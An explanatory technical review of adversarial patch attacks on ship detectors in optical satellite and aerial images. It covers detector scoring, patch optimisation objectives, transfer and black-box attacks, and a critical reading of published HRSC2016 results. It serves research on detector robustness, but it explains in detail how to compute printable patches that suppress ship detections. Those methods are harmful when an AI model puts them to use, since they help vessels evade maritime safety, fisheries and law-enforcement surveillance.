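# Adversarial patch attacks on ship detection in satellite and aerial images

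## Ship detection from above and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of an image and is computed to cause errors in a neural network that processes the image. It can be pixels pasted into an image file or a printed sheet photographed as part of the scene. Researchers first made patches for photographs of everyday objects and later used them against networks that analyse satellite and aerial images, including ship detectors, which draw a box around each ship and give each box a confidence score.

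Many public bodies look for ships from above. *CMS Overview*, a leaflet from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) on its satellite service, lists safety, security, customs, law enforcement, pollution monitoring and fisheries control among the uses. It reports 765 registered organisations and 6,411 image products delivered in 2024. Kanjir, Greidanus and Oštir (2018), in *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, add defence, piracy and irregular migration. Satellites can detect ships even when the crew has switched off the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast by which ships report identity and position. Software does most of the searching because there is far more imagery than analysts could examine. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, ran neural networks over 2 petabytes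 of it. Their ship counts came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from microwave echoes, by day or night and through cloud. A printed pattern matters chiefly for the other main kind of imagery, optical images, which are in effect photographs.

### From an image to a list of boxes

A satellite scene is usually too large for a network to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles of, say, 512 by 512 pixels. The network turns each tile into a grid of numerical features and predicts candidate boxes from them. In YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, every cell of the grid predicts several boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for every class of object (Lee and Kolter, 2019, *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*). Most candidate boxes lie on empty water, and a single ship has several around it.

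Two filters thin them out, and *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) gives the order. The software first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Then, wherever two surviving boxes overlap too much, it deletes the one with the lower score. This second step is non-maximum suppression. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

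$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose a detector draws four boxes around one ship, with scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.25. The detector discards the last box because its score is below the threshold, then removes the middle two as duplicates, so the operator sees only the box at 0.92. A patch that pushed only that box below the threshold would not hide the ship, because the box at 0.88 would take its place. To hide the ship, the patch has to get every score below 0.25, but not necessarily to zero.

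The threshold is a choice, and some services leave part of that choice to the user. EMSA's *Copernicus Maritime Surveillance Product Catalogue* (2019) assigns a confidence level to each vessel detection. Confidence below 50% is low, 50% or more is high, 75% or more is very high, and 100% means that other data have confirmed the vessel.

Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each one. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of regions at about 20,000 per image. A one-stage detector, such as SSD or YOLO, skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes directly. Transformer detectors compare all parts of the image with one another and output a final set of boxes, so they don't need non-maximum suppression. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv10,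 a one-stage network, also dropped this step.

YOLO versions also differ in a way that matters for attacks. According to Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, versions up to YOLOv7 compute a separate "objectness" score for whether any object is present, while YOLOv8 and its successors have only class scores. In the 107 papers they reviewed, YOLO versions were by far the most frequent target, followed by Faster R-CNN and SSD. Only a few studies attacked transformers, so the published results are a poor guide to how well those would resist attacks.

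A bounding box can be upright or oriented. An upright box has sides parallel to the edges of the image and is defined by its width, its height and the two coordinates of its centre. An oriented box also has an angle. The difference is large for ships. A ship 150 m long and 20 m wide that lies diagonally in the image needs an upright box of about 120 by 120 m, and the hull fills only about a fifth of it. If a second ship of the same size is moored alongside, the two upright boxes have an IoU of about 0.64, so a suppression threshold of 0.5 would delete one of the two correct detections. Oriented boxes around the same hulls barely overlap. Dataset builders have responded by providing oriented labels. *OBB-PBD* (2026) names DOTA, a large collection of aerial images, and HRSC2016, a collection of ship images, as benchmarks that have them.

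### Pixels and metres

Ground sample distance is the width on the ground that one image pixel covers. It determines how much detail of a ship or patch the network receives. Take a ship 150 m long and 22 m wide with a 10 m square panel on its deck.

| Ground sample distance | Ship, in pixels | Panel, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 300 × 44 | 20 × 20 (400 in all) |
| 3 m | 50 × 7 | 3.3 × 3.3 (about 11) |
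| 10 m | 15 × 2 | 1 × 1 |

At a resolution of 0.5 m per pixel, the image can show a pattern on the panel. At 3 m, only a few blotches of the pattern remain, and at 10 m the panel's colours average into a single pixel, although the ship may still be detectable as a short streak.

Optical satellites in EMSA's catalogue have resolutions from 30 cm (WorldView-3) to 1.5 m (SPOT 6 and 7). The stated resolution can overstate the detail in an image. For example, the sensor on the Pléiades satellites samples the ground every 70 cm, and the supplier resamples the result to 50 cm, which adds pixels but no detail. Resolution varies even more across research datasets. *VesselBench-800K* (Hong, Li and Chanussot, 2026) lists HRSC2016 at 0.4 to 2 m and LEVIR-Ship at 16 m, so a patch that works on HRSC2016 has benefited from relatively fine resolution.

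### Scoring a detector and an attack

A detector's box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box around a ship is at least 0.5. For example, a detector might return nine boxes for an image of a harbour with ten ships. If eight boxes meet this threshold and the ninth is on a breakwater, precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 8/9, or 89%. Recall, the share of the ships present that the detector finds, is 8/10, or 80%.

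Both figures move with the confidence threshold. Raising it may remove the breakwater and lose two faint ships along with it. Average precision (AP) gets around this by combining precision and recall over all thresholds. One goes down the list of boxes from the highest score to the lowest, notes the precision each time a new ship turns up, adds these values and divides by the number of ships. If the breakwater comes sixth in the list, the first five ships each contribute 1, the next three contribute 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9, and the two missed ships contribute nothing:

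$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{5+0.857+0.875+0.889}{10}\approx 0.76$$

Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways. Where a detector handles several classes, the mean of their APs is the mAP.

In practice, "all thresholds" means all thresholds above some floor, and the choice of floor affects the measured mAP. Lee and Kolter measured the same unattacked YOLOv3 network at 55.4% mAP with a floor of 0.001 and 40.9% with a floor of 0.5.

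If each of the ten ships then carries a patch and the detector finds only three of the eight it found before, recall drops to 30%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds. Here it is 5/8, or 62.5%, if one counts only ships that the detector had found in the clean image, and 7/10, or 70%, if one counts every ship that it now misses. ASRs are therefore hard to compare without their definitions. A fall in AP can also mislead, because a patch may lower AP by causing false boxes on open water while the detector still finds every real ship.

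### What sets a patch apart

The better-known adversarial examples change every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. They work well on image files, but Shrestha and colleagues point out that printing, lighting and a second pass through a camera largely destroy them. To use them against a satellite, an attacker would also need access to the image after the satellite had taken it. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) calls this a digital attack; in a physical attack, someone alters the target or the imaging process beforehand. An attacker using a patch makes no attempt to hide the change, and alters the pixels in one small area as strongly as necessary while leaving the rest alone, so the patch can be a real object on a deck. Researchers often paste the pattern into finished images,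 however, so not every patch experiment is physical.

Ordinary camouflage hides a ship from human eyes by making it resemble its surroundings. A patch can be garish, and an analyst viewing the image would probably see a ship with an odd panel on it. The term "adversarial camouflage" blurs this difference because it refers to a computed texture wrapped over an object's whole three-dimensional surface, which Shrestha and colleagues treat as an extension of the patch.

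Occlusion alone is harder to rule out. Anything that covers part of a ship removes evidence that the detector relies on, so a tarpaulin might work as well as a computed patch. Researchers usually check this with a random-patch control, which puts a patch of noise of the same size in the same place. Without it, they cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of occlusion. If the detector misses one of the eight ships in the harbour with the noise patch and five with the computed patch, the pattern accounts for roughly four of the misses. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, ran this control on ships in HRSC2016. Against one small YOLOv5 network, their patch had an ASR of 49.3%, compared with 10.5% for noise.

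### What the attacker wants and knows

Kanjir and colleagues divide ship detection into finding a vessel, assigning it a class such as tanker or fishing boat, and identifying the individual vessel. They argue that satellite images alone are generally not enough for the third task. Patches can interfere with the first two. In an evasion attack, the detector draws no box around a ship that is present. In a misclassification attack, it detects the ship but assigns it the wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "cargo ship" for a naval vessel, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer.

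The attacker's knowledge affects the results at least as much as the attacker's aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the patch with full access to the target network's weights. If the weights are hidden, the attack is called black-box, and the attacker has two options. The first is to submit many images to the network, if the operator allows it, and infer from the outputs how the network responds. The second is to compute the patch against a surrogate model, a network that the attacker holds, and hope that the patch also works on the hidden one. A patch that does is said to transfer.

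Liu, Ding and colleagues call black-box attacks the more realistic threat because most deployed systems conceal their internals, and that seems right for a maritime agency's detector. White-box results show what an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do. For other attackers, the transfer results are more relevant, along with how closely the surrogate model resembled the target.

### Early history

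Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the patch as an attack on image classifiers, networks that give a whole image one label. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the classifier's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. They had computed the sticker over many images at random positions, sizes and rotations, so it did not depend on one scene. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was much less effective at fooling the classifier.

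The patch worked partly because a classifier must give each image a single label, which tends to be that of the most conspicuous item. Brown and colleagues therefore expected an object detector to label the patch a toaster and still detect the other objects.

Liu, Yang and colleagues showed an example of this, in which Faster R-CNN still recognised everything around the toaster patch. They trained their own patch, DPatch, to attack the positions and classes of the boxes together, until the network detected the patch's area as the only object in the image. On a standard set of everyday photographs, a small square in the corner cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98%. A patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, which looked like nearly perfect transfer.

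Lee and Kolter found that the DPatch procedure never restricted pixel values to the range that an image can hold, so its patches contained colours that no printer or screen could produce. The transfer figures presumably suffer from the same defect. With pixel values restricted, DPatch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 only from 55.4% to 39.6%, while Lee and Kolter's own method, which simply maximises the detector's error on the real objects, lowered it to 13.8%. Their paper reports a fall from 55.4% to single digits, but that compares the baseline at one confidence threshold with the attack at another. With both at a threshold of 0.5, the fall is still large, from 40.9% to 7.2%.

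They also printed the patch on plain paper and held it in front of a webcam, where it suppressed detections of objects it did not cover. Earlier physical attacks on detectors, such as stickers on stop signs, had altered the target itself. The webcam test was only a demonstration, with no count of successes, and the patch had less effect on distant objects and failed against high-confidence detections. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) later applied the same method to four Faster R-CNN detectors for overhead images.

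## How a patch is computed and why it suppresses a detection

Training a detector means adjusting its weights until its boxes match the labels on a fixed set of images. To compute a patch, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels until the boxes disappear. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) did this for people in front of security cameras, and Shrestha and colleagues report that most attacks on overhead images now use the same method.

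### The patched image and the objective

The attacker first needs a formula for the image that contains the patch:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot T(\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the patch. The transformation $T$ resizes, rotates and recolours the patch and places it on an empty canvas the size of the image. The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Where $M$ is 0, the image is unchanged. If a deck pixel has a brightness of 0.3 and the patch pixel over it has 0.9, the result is 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

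The formula pastes the patch over the ship and treats each pixel as belonging wholly to one or the other. This is a simplification, because in a real satellite image the pixels along the edge of a panel mix the panel's colours with the deck's.

The attacker then looks for the patch $\delta^{*}$ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\mathrm{det}}(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{nps}}L_{\mathrm{nps}}(\delta)+\lambda_{\mathrm{tv}}L_{\mathrm{tv}}(\delta)$$

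The detector is $f$, and the detection loss $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is computed from its output, usually as the highest confidence score. The placement $t$ is a random choice of size, angle, position and lighting, and it determines $M$ and $T$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and placements. Averaging produces one patch for many ships instead of a pattern tailored to a single image.

The other two terms depend on the patch alone. Thys and colleagues define them as

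$$L_{\mathrm{nps}}=\sum_{p\in\delta}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|,\qquad L_{\mathrm{tv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The non-printability term $L_{\mathrm{nps}}$ adds up the distances between each patch pixel $p$ and the closest colour $c$ in a set $C$ of printable colours. The total-variation term $L_{\mathrm{tv}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, where $i$ and $j$ count rows and columns. A patch of one colour has a total variation of zero, while in a chequerboard of zeros and ones every pixel contributes √2. Minimising this term favours smooth patterns, which survive printing and blur better than fine noise.

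The weights $\lambda$ determine how much suppression the attacker gives up for a smooth, printable pattern, and Thys and colleagues chose theirs by trial and error. Because these terms are penalties, not limits, the final patch can still contain colours that printers cannot reproduce. Liu, Ding and colleagues used squared versions of both terms for their ship patch. They also kept every pixel value between 0 and 255, which avoids the defect Lee and Kolter found in DPatch.

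### One step of the optimisation

Thys and colleagues begin with a square of random pixels. They run the detector on clean photographs to get a box around each person. They then paste the current patch at a fixed position in each box, with random rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and run the detector again. The loss combines the highest score from this second run with the two penalties.

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then works backwards from the loss through every layer to the patch. It computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each colour value in the patch rose slightly. The optimiser shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts with new photographs and new random placements. Liu, Ding and colleagues went through their training images 200 times in this way.

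Backpropagation requires the network's weights, so the basic method is a white-box attack. The method has changed little since 2019. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds on the same procedure and attacks the same detector, YOLOv2, so that its results are comparable with older ones.

Where the attacker reads the score affects the optimisation. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, read it before the sigmoid, the function that converts the network's raw output into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. Reading the score after the sigmoid would therefore make the gradient weakest for the ships with the highest scores. They also read it before non-maximum suppression, but this does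 not change the highest score, because suppression deletes a box only in favour of one that scores higher.

### Three boxes on one ship

Suppose a detector draws three heavily overlapping boxes on a ship, with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.30, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Lowering only the top score does not hide the ship, because the detector still reports the 0.81 box.

An attack on the highest score gets around this because the highest score doesn't always belong to the same box. The table shows how such an attack might run. The numbers are invented, and each row stands for many small steps.

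| Stage | Box A | Box B | Box C | Highest score | Box reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.92 | A |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.79 | B |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.69 | A |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.58 | B |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | none |

The optimisation lowers A's score until B's is the highest, then lowers B's until A's is the highest again. The boxes share many features, so lowering one score usually changes the others too, and can raise them. Box C's score rises here, and if it overtook A's and B's, the next steps would lower it. At stage 4 all three scores are below the 0.5 threshold, so the detector no longer reports the ship. The optimisation continues because the threshold isn't part of the loss. Lowering the scores further helps the patch work when it is placed awkwardly or when an operator uses a lower threshold.

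The average confidence is a less reliable target than the maximum. Boxes scoring 0.92, 0.20 and 0.05 average 0.39, but the detector still reports the ship because of the first. Some attacks use an average anyway. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, minimises the mean confidence over the objects, so every object contributes to every optimisation step. With a maximum over the whole image, as in the loss of Liu, Ding and colleagues, each step acts on only one ship, even in a crowded harbour. *AdvART* (2023), an attack on person detectors, uses only the top box to speed up the computation.

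### Why covering part of a ship can be enough

The optimisation finds a pattern that works without revealing why it works. Three explanations are common, and the evidence for them differs.

One reason a patch can affect predictions beyond the pixels it covers is the receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a given feature in the network. A feature computed by a 3 × 3 filter depends on 9 pixels. Applying a second such filter to the output of the first widens the region to 5 × 5 pixels, and after five layers it measures 11 × 11. Detectors also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the region grow much faster. In YOLOv2 the final grid is 32 times coarser than the image, so at 0.5 m per pixel each cell spans 16 m, and its features depend on a wider area. A panel near the bridge can therefore change predictions for cells further along the deck.

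There is good evidence that a patch can act at a distance. Lee and Kolter's printed sheet suppressed detections of objects it did not cover, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) treats such non-overlapping patches as a separate type. For overhead images, Shrestha and colleagues describe a comparison on cars in which a patch in the surroundings was more effective than one on the car in digital tests, but less effective in physical tests. Some defences with mathematical guarantees also rely on this mechanism, limiting receptive fields so that a patch affects fewer features. However, these results don't show how much of a patch's strength comes from the size of the receptive field. Measuring that would require testing patches at several distances from the target, using detectors that differ in receptive field and little else.

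Another explanation is that networks give more weight to local texture than to overall shape, so a small area of intense pattern outweighs a long, plain hull. This is conjecture for ship patches. The experiments of Thys and colleagues and of Liu, Ding and colleagues are compatible with it, but also with other explanations. A proper test would be to train one detector to rely on shape and another on texture, then attack both with patches of the same size.

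In *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether some parts of an object matter more to a detection than others. They divided each object's box into a grid, covered one cell at a time and measured how far the detection score fell and the predicted box moved. They then attacked the cells with the largest effect. On DIOR, a collection of aerial images with 20 classes of object, this left Faster R-CNN with a recall of 55.8%, compared with 61.3% when they picked the cells at random. Position therefore made a difference, but their perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels, far too little for a printed patch, so the effect may not be the same size for one.

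The last explanation follows from the design of the software, which discards any detection whose confidence score is below a threshold. A patch only has to push the scores just below that threshold, so a hull that remains obvious to a person can still go unreported. This doesn't explain why a small pattern can lower the scores so far.

Liu, Ding and colleagues had lower success rates on ships than those reported for everyday photographs. They suggest this is because ships are large and the patches were too small to cover the key features, but they did not vary the patch size to check.

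Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 of their detectors were sensitive to plain mid-grey patches, which contain no optimised pattern. They suspect a side effect of training, because developers commonly fill the empty margins of training images with that grey. If so, a grey patch may hide objects better than noise does, and a random-patch control would miss this. Liu, Ding and colleagues padded their ship images with grey but used only noise as a control, so a plain grey control would have been a useful addition.

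### Objectness, class score and box position

In YOLO versions up to YOLOv7, a box's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its class score. A box with an objectness of 0.95 and a ship probability of 0.97 has a confidence of 0.92. Halving either score reduces the confidence to 0.46, so based on the arithmetic alone, an attacker could target either one.

The choice of which score to minimise matters because the detector can still output a box when the class score drops. The class probabilities in YOLOv2 add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "person" raises that of other classes. Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tended to make the detector assign people to a different class. One patch, computed by minimising the product of the class and objectness scores, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a patch to transfer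 poorly to detectors that have no teddy bear class.

They compared the losses at a confidence threshold of 0.4. The detector still found 26.5% of the people when the patch was trained to lower the objectness score, 39.3% when it was trained to lower the product of the objectness and class scores, and 77.6% when it was trained to lower the class score alone. The last figure is not far below the 87.1% for a patch of random noise. Without a patch, the figure was 100% because they used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers.

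Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless list the advantage of objectness losses as "not established", because no controlled comparison in their corpus measures it. Thys and colleagues made such a comparison and found a large gap, but they used a single detector and photographs of people, and later results are less consistent. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports that the objectness loss worked well on YOLOv5 and the class loss on Faster R-CNN, but that minimising both scores together worked best in every case. Thys and colleagues had found their combination weaker than objectness alone. Part of the difference may come from how each study combined the scores.

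The Faster R-CNN result also does not fit well with Shrestha and colleagues' argument that a region the proposal stage never generates cannot reach the classifier, which should give attacks on objectness an advantage. The advantage may be missing because the proposal stage passes on a fixed number of the highest-ranked regions, so lowering all their scores together changes little.

Which score the loss should use to suppress ship detections is still an open question. The detectors used by Liu, Ding and colleagues have only one class, "ship", so a patch cannot make them label a ship as something else. Their loss uses the overall confidence of the box, and they did not compare it with alternatives.

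An attacker can also try to move the predicted boxes off the ship, but this does little unless the loss also includes the objectness or class score. In tests on YOLOv3 for driving scenes, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found no benefit from a loss based only on the overlap between predicted and true boxes. Multiplying the overlap by either score improved the average transfer to other detectors.

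Sun and colleagues explain how a position loss can interfere with the rest of the attack. An older method pulls the coordinates of each box towards a target of 100,000, which is far outside any image. The boxes can never reach this target, so the gradient stays large throughout and outweighs the gradient from the class score. Adding this loss to a class loss barely changed the recall of Faster R-CNN on DIOR, from 61.7% to 61.5%, whereas their own box-drifting loss, which stops acting once the boxes no longer overlap the original, lowered it to 55.8%. They count an attack as successful if the new box has an IoU below 0.5 with the old one, but such an attack does not always hide the ship, because a displaced box would still alert an analyst to something nearby.

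### Detectors without an objectness score

YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so a loss that minimises objectness can't be used against it. Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, instead minimised class scores when computing a camouflage texture for a rendered truck. They did this for boxes that lay largely on the truck, and included every class so that the truck would not be detected as something else. They also reduced the overlap between the predicted boxes and the true one, which they found lowered the class scores further. On new rendered images, the AP of YOLOv8 fell to about 1%, which shows that the lack of an objectness score does not by itself protect a detector. The texture covered the whole truck and was tested only in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how well a panel on a ship's deck would work.

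Bayer and colleagues had to adapt the loss to each detector's design. They minimised the highest objectness score for YOLOv7 and the highest class score for YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and the transformer detector RT-DETR. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, one that matches several boxes to each object and one that matches a single box, so they minimised the sum of the highest scores from both sets.

Transformers are harder to assess. The network compares its candidate detections with one another, so lowering one candidate's score may raise another's. In tests on images of people, not ships, Bayer and colleagues found that patches computed on the transformer RT-DETR transferred poorly to other detectors. These patches also did less damage to RT-DETR itself than patches computed on most other architectures. If robustness were the whole explanation, those other patches should have failed too. The result suggests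 that the loss used to compute the patches doesn't suit this kind of detector, although Bayer and colleagues did not try a different one.

### One patch for many views

A patch computed for one exact view can fail when the ship turns or a cloud dims the light. Expectation over transformation addresses this by optimising the patch's average effect over many random changes, represented by $t$ in the objective. Each step estimates this average from a few random changes, because it is impossible to compute it over every possible view.

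A low average score across angles does not guarantee that a patch will hide a ship on a particular satellite pass. In an example with two angles and a detection threshold of 0.5, patch A leaves the ship with scores of 0.10 and 0.80 (average 0.45), patch B with 0.35 and 0.35 (average 0.35), and patch C with 0.05 and 0.55 (average 0.30). Choosing the patch with the lowest average rules out A, which works at only one angle, but it also selects C over B, even though only B hides the ship at both angles.

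Training prepares a patch only for the changes that the attacker includes. Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person during training, and it failed mostly when it was off-centre. They rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, which suits a person holding a board, but a ship in a satellite image can point in any direction. A patch for ships must therefore either turn with the hull during training or work at every angle. Liu, Ding and colleagues rotate their patch and apply rain, blur and changes of brightness only to the ship (localized augmentation). The usual random changes don't reproduce how a real viewing angle alters what the sensor records, which matters most for printed patches.

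### Scaling the patch to the ship

Ships differ in length by a factor of ten or more, so a patch large enough to cover a small boat would cover only a tiny part of a tanker. Attackers therefore resize the patch in proportion to the target's bounding box. This is easy in software, but a physical patch would have to be a larger panel on every larger ship. A patch that spans a tenth of the ship's length is 3 m wide on a 30 m trawler and 30 m wide on a 300 m container ship.

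Upright boxes also make the size of the patch depend on the ship's orientation if the patch covers a fixed share of the box's area. The 150 m ship from the earlier example carries a patch with nearly five times the area when it lies diagonally than when it lies parallel to the edge of the image. Oriented boxes avoid this problem.

Scaling the patch doesn't remove the effect of distance. Shrestha and colleagues cite an attack on cars seen from drones in which patch size was matched to flight height. Its success rate against YOLOv3 still fell from 96% at 25–40 m to 87% at 105–120 m. They point out that a correctly scaled patch can fail simply because the image no longer resolves enough detail.

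### Attacking a detector with hidden weights

Without the detector's weights, an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly and needs another way to work out how to change the patch. One option is to query the detector. In principle, the attacker could change one colour value of the patch at a time and record how the confidence changes. The 64 by 64 pixel patch of Liu, Ding and colleagues has 12,288 such values, so a single step would take more than 12,000 queries. Practical methods use fewer queries. Differential evolution, for example, keeps a population of candidate patches, combines them and retains those that lower the confidence.

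Such a search needs many outputs from the detector, preferably with exact scores. A maritime agency that publishes only finished reports, or confidence levels in broad bands, provides far less information. If the attacker cannot submit image files, each query requires putting a patch on a ship and waiting for a satellite to image it.

The alternative is to compute the patch on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target detector. Using more than one surrogate makes the patch less dependent on the peculiarities of any single network. The 2026 driving attack described above trains on two detectors and continually adjusts the weight of each. Thys and colleagues used only YOLOv2 and reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

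Bayer and colleagues tested transfer more broadly, with 280 patches computed on 28 detectors. Many patches worked on architectures other than the one they were computed on, and patches computed on larger networks generally transferred better. But all the detectors were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, so the experiment did not test transfer between detectors with different training data. An attacker targeting an agency's ship detector would probably know neither its architecture nor its training data.

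## Digital experiments with patches added to overhead images

Researchers usually test patches for overhead images in software. They paste the patch into existing images, rerun the detector and count the objects it now misses. In August 2025, Liu, Ding and colleagues released the main experiment of this kind on ships in optical images. Most other studies tested patches on aircraft or cars, or reported a single score for ships and many other classes together, so most of the evidence that patches can hide ships comes from this one experiment.

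### Three YOLOv5 detectors on HRSC2016

*Oriented Object Detection in Aerial Images with Box Boundary-Aware Vectors* (2020) describes HRSC2016 as 1,061 images from Google Earth. They contain 2,976 labelled ships, some in port and some at sea. Liu, Ding and colleagues trained three versions of YOLOv5 (N, S and M, from smallest to largest) on 436 of the images, used 181 for validation and kept 444 for testing.

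Before training, they removed every ship that covered less than 0.05% of its image, so that each remaining ship had a reasonable area for a patch. In a square image resized to the detector's input of 640 by 640 pixels, a ship at this cut-off covers a box of about 14 by 14 pixels, and its patch would be at most five pixels wide. The exclusion makes sense for the experiment, but the results therefore don't apply to small boats in wide scenes. The paper does not give the number of ships removed.

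The researchers computed a separate patch for each detector, with full access to its weights. The software scaled a 64-by-64-pixel pattern to each ship's bounding box at a ratio of 0.12, rotated it and shifted it at random. The researchers compared the finished patch with a patch of random noise. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | AP, noise | AP, patch | Recall, noise | Recall, patch | ASR, noise | ASR, patch |
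|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 92.7 | 38.5 | 93.3 | 42.7 | 7.1 | 54.1 |
| YOLOv5-S | 88.3 | 38.5 | 89.7 | 43.7 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| YOLOv5-N | 88.8 | 30.9 | 89.9 | 35.7 | 7.6 | 58.0 |

The noise patch covers the same area as the computed one but hides few ships, so occlusion explains only a small part of the effect. After subtracting the ASR for noise, the pattern accounts for 39 to 50 percentage points. The detectors still found between 36% and 44% of the ships. An attacker who knew everything about the detector could hide roughly half the ships, which is a serious loss for a surveillance service, but a single crew could not count on being hidden.

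The paper's text and results table are inconsistent. The text gives 42.7% as the recall of N under attack, but the table gives that figure for M. The text also gives the AP on clean images as 94.8% for N, 96.6% for S and 96.9% for M, while the table gives both AP and recall as 99.0% for all three. Three networks of different sizes are unlikely to tie on both measures. One possible explanation is that the table's scores use each detector's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers, as Thys and colleagues did, which makes every score start near 100%. A recall of 42.7% would then mean that the detector still found 42.7% of the ships it had detected before the attack, not 42.7% of all the ships present. These inconsistencies don't change the main result, because the patch lowers AP by about 60 points and the two sets of clean AP figures differ by at most about 4.

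The definition of ASR is a bigger problem for comparing studies. The paper cites DPatch for its metrics and gives no formula. If ASR were the share of previously detected ships that the detector now misses, the table's recall figures would imply 56.9% for M and 63.9% for N, but the reported values are 54.1% and 58.0%. For noise on M, the reported value is instead higher than the implied one, at 7.1% compared with 5.8%. ASR and recall may use different confidence thresholds. Rows of the table can still be compared with each other, but comparing these success rates with those of another paper would be unwise.

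### Augmenting only the ships

The paper introduces localized augmentation. Augmentation means randomly altering the training images, for example by darkening or blurring them, so that the patch does not depend on one set of conditions. Attackers normally alter the whole image, but Liu, Ding and colleagues argue that this can produce false detections in the background that are unrelated to the patch and destabilise the optimisation.

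This is plausible because the loss function minimises the highest confidence score in the image. If the alterations created a confident false box on a quay, the next optimisation step would lower that box's score instead of the ships' scores. To avoid this, the method cuts out each labelled ship, applies one randomly chosen change (darkening, brightening, simulated rain or blur) and puts the ship back into the unaltered scene. Ships in the same image can receive different changes. The method also adjusts the patch's contrast, brightness and noise to suit the scene.

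The method probably does not fully separate ships from the background. YOLOv5 uses upright boxes, and the hull of a long ship lying diagonally fills only about a fifth of its box. If the method cuts out these boxes, most of the area it alters around such a ship is water or quay.

To test the idea, they computed patches with no augmentation, with augmentation of the whole image and with localized augmentation. They tried each patch on all three detectors. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

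| Patch computed on | Augmentation | On M | On S | On N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | none | 42.0 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| M | whole image | 49.3 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| M | ships only | 54.1 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| S | none | 32.0 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| S | whole image | 33.1 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| S | ships only | 34.5 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| N | none | 32.9 | 40.6 | 58.8 |
| N | whole image | 27.0 | 39.2 | 56.3 |
| N | ships only | 31.3 | 41.9 | 58.0 |

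In the white-box setting, where the patch attacks the detector it was computed on, localized augmentation raises the ASR on M from 42.0% to 54.1%. The ASR rises by 1.1 points on S and falls by 0.8 points on N. If the test images contain their proportional share of the ships, about 1,250, the sampling error of each percentage is about 1.4 points. Results may also vary between runs because the optimisation places and rotates the patch at random, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The changes on S and N are therefore too small to show that the augmentation helps or hurts, and only one of the three detectors provides evidence of a white-box benefit.

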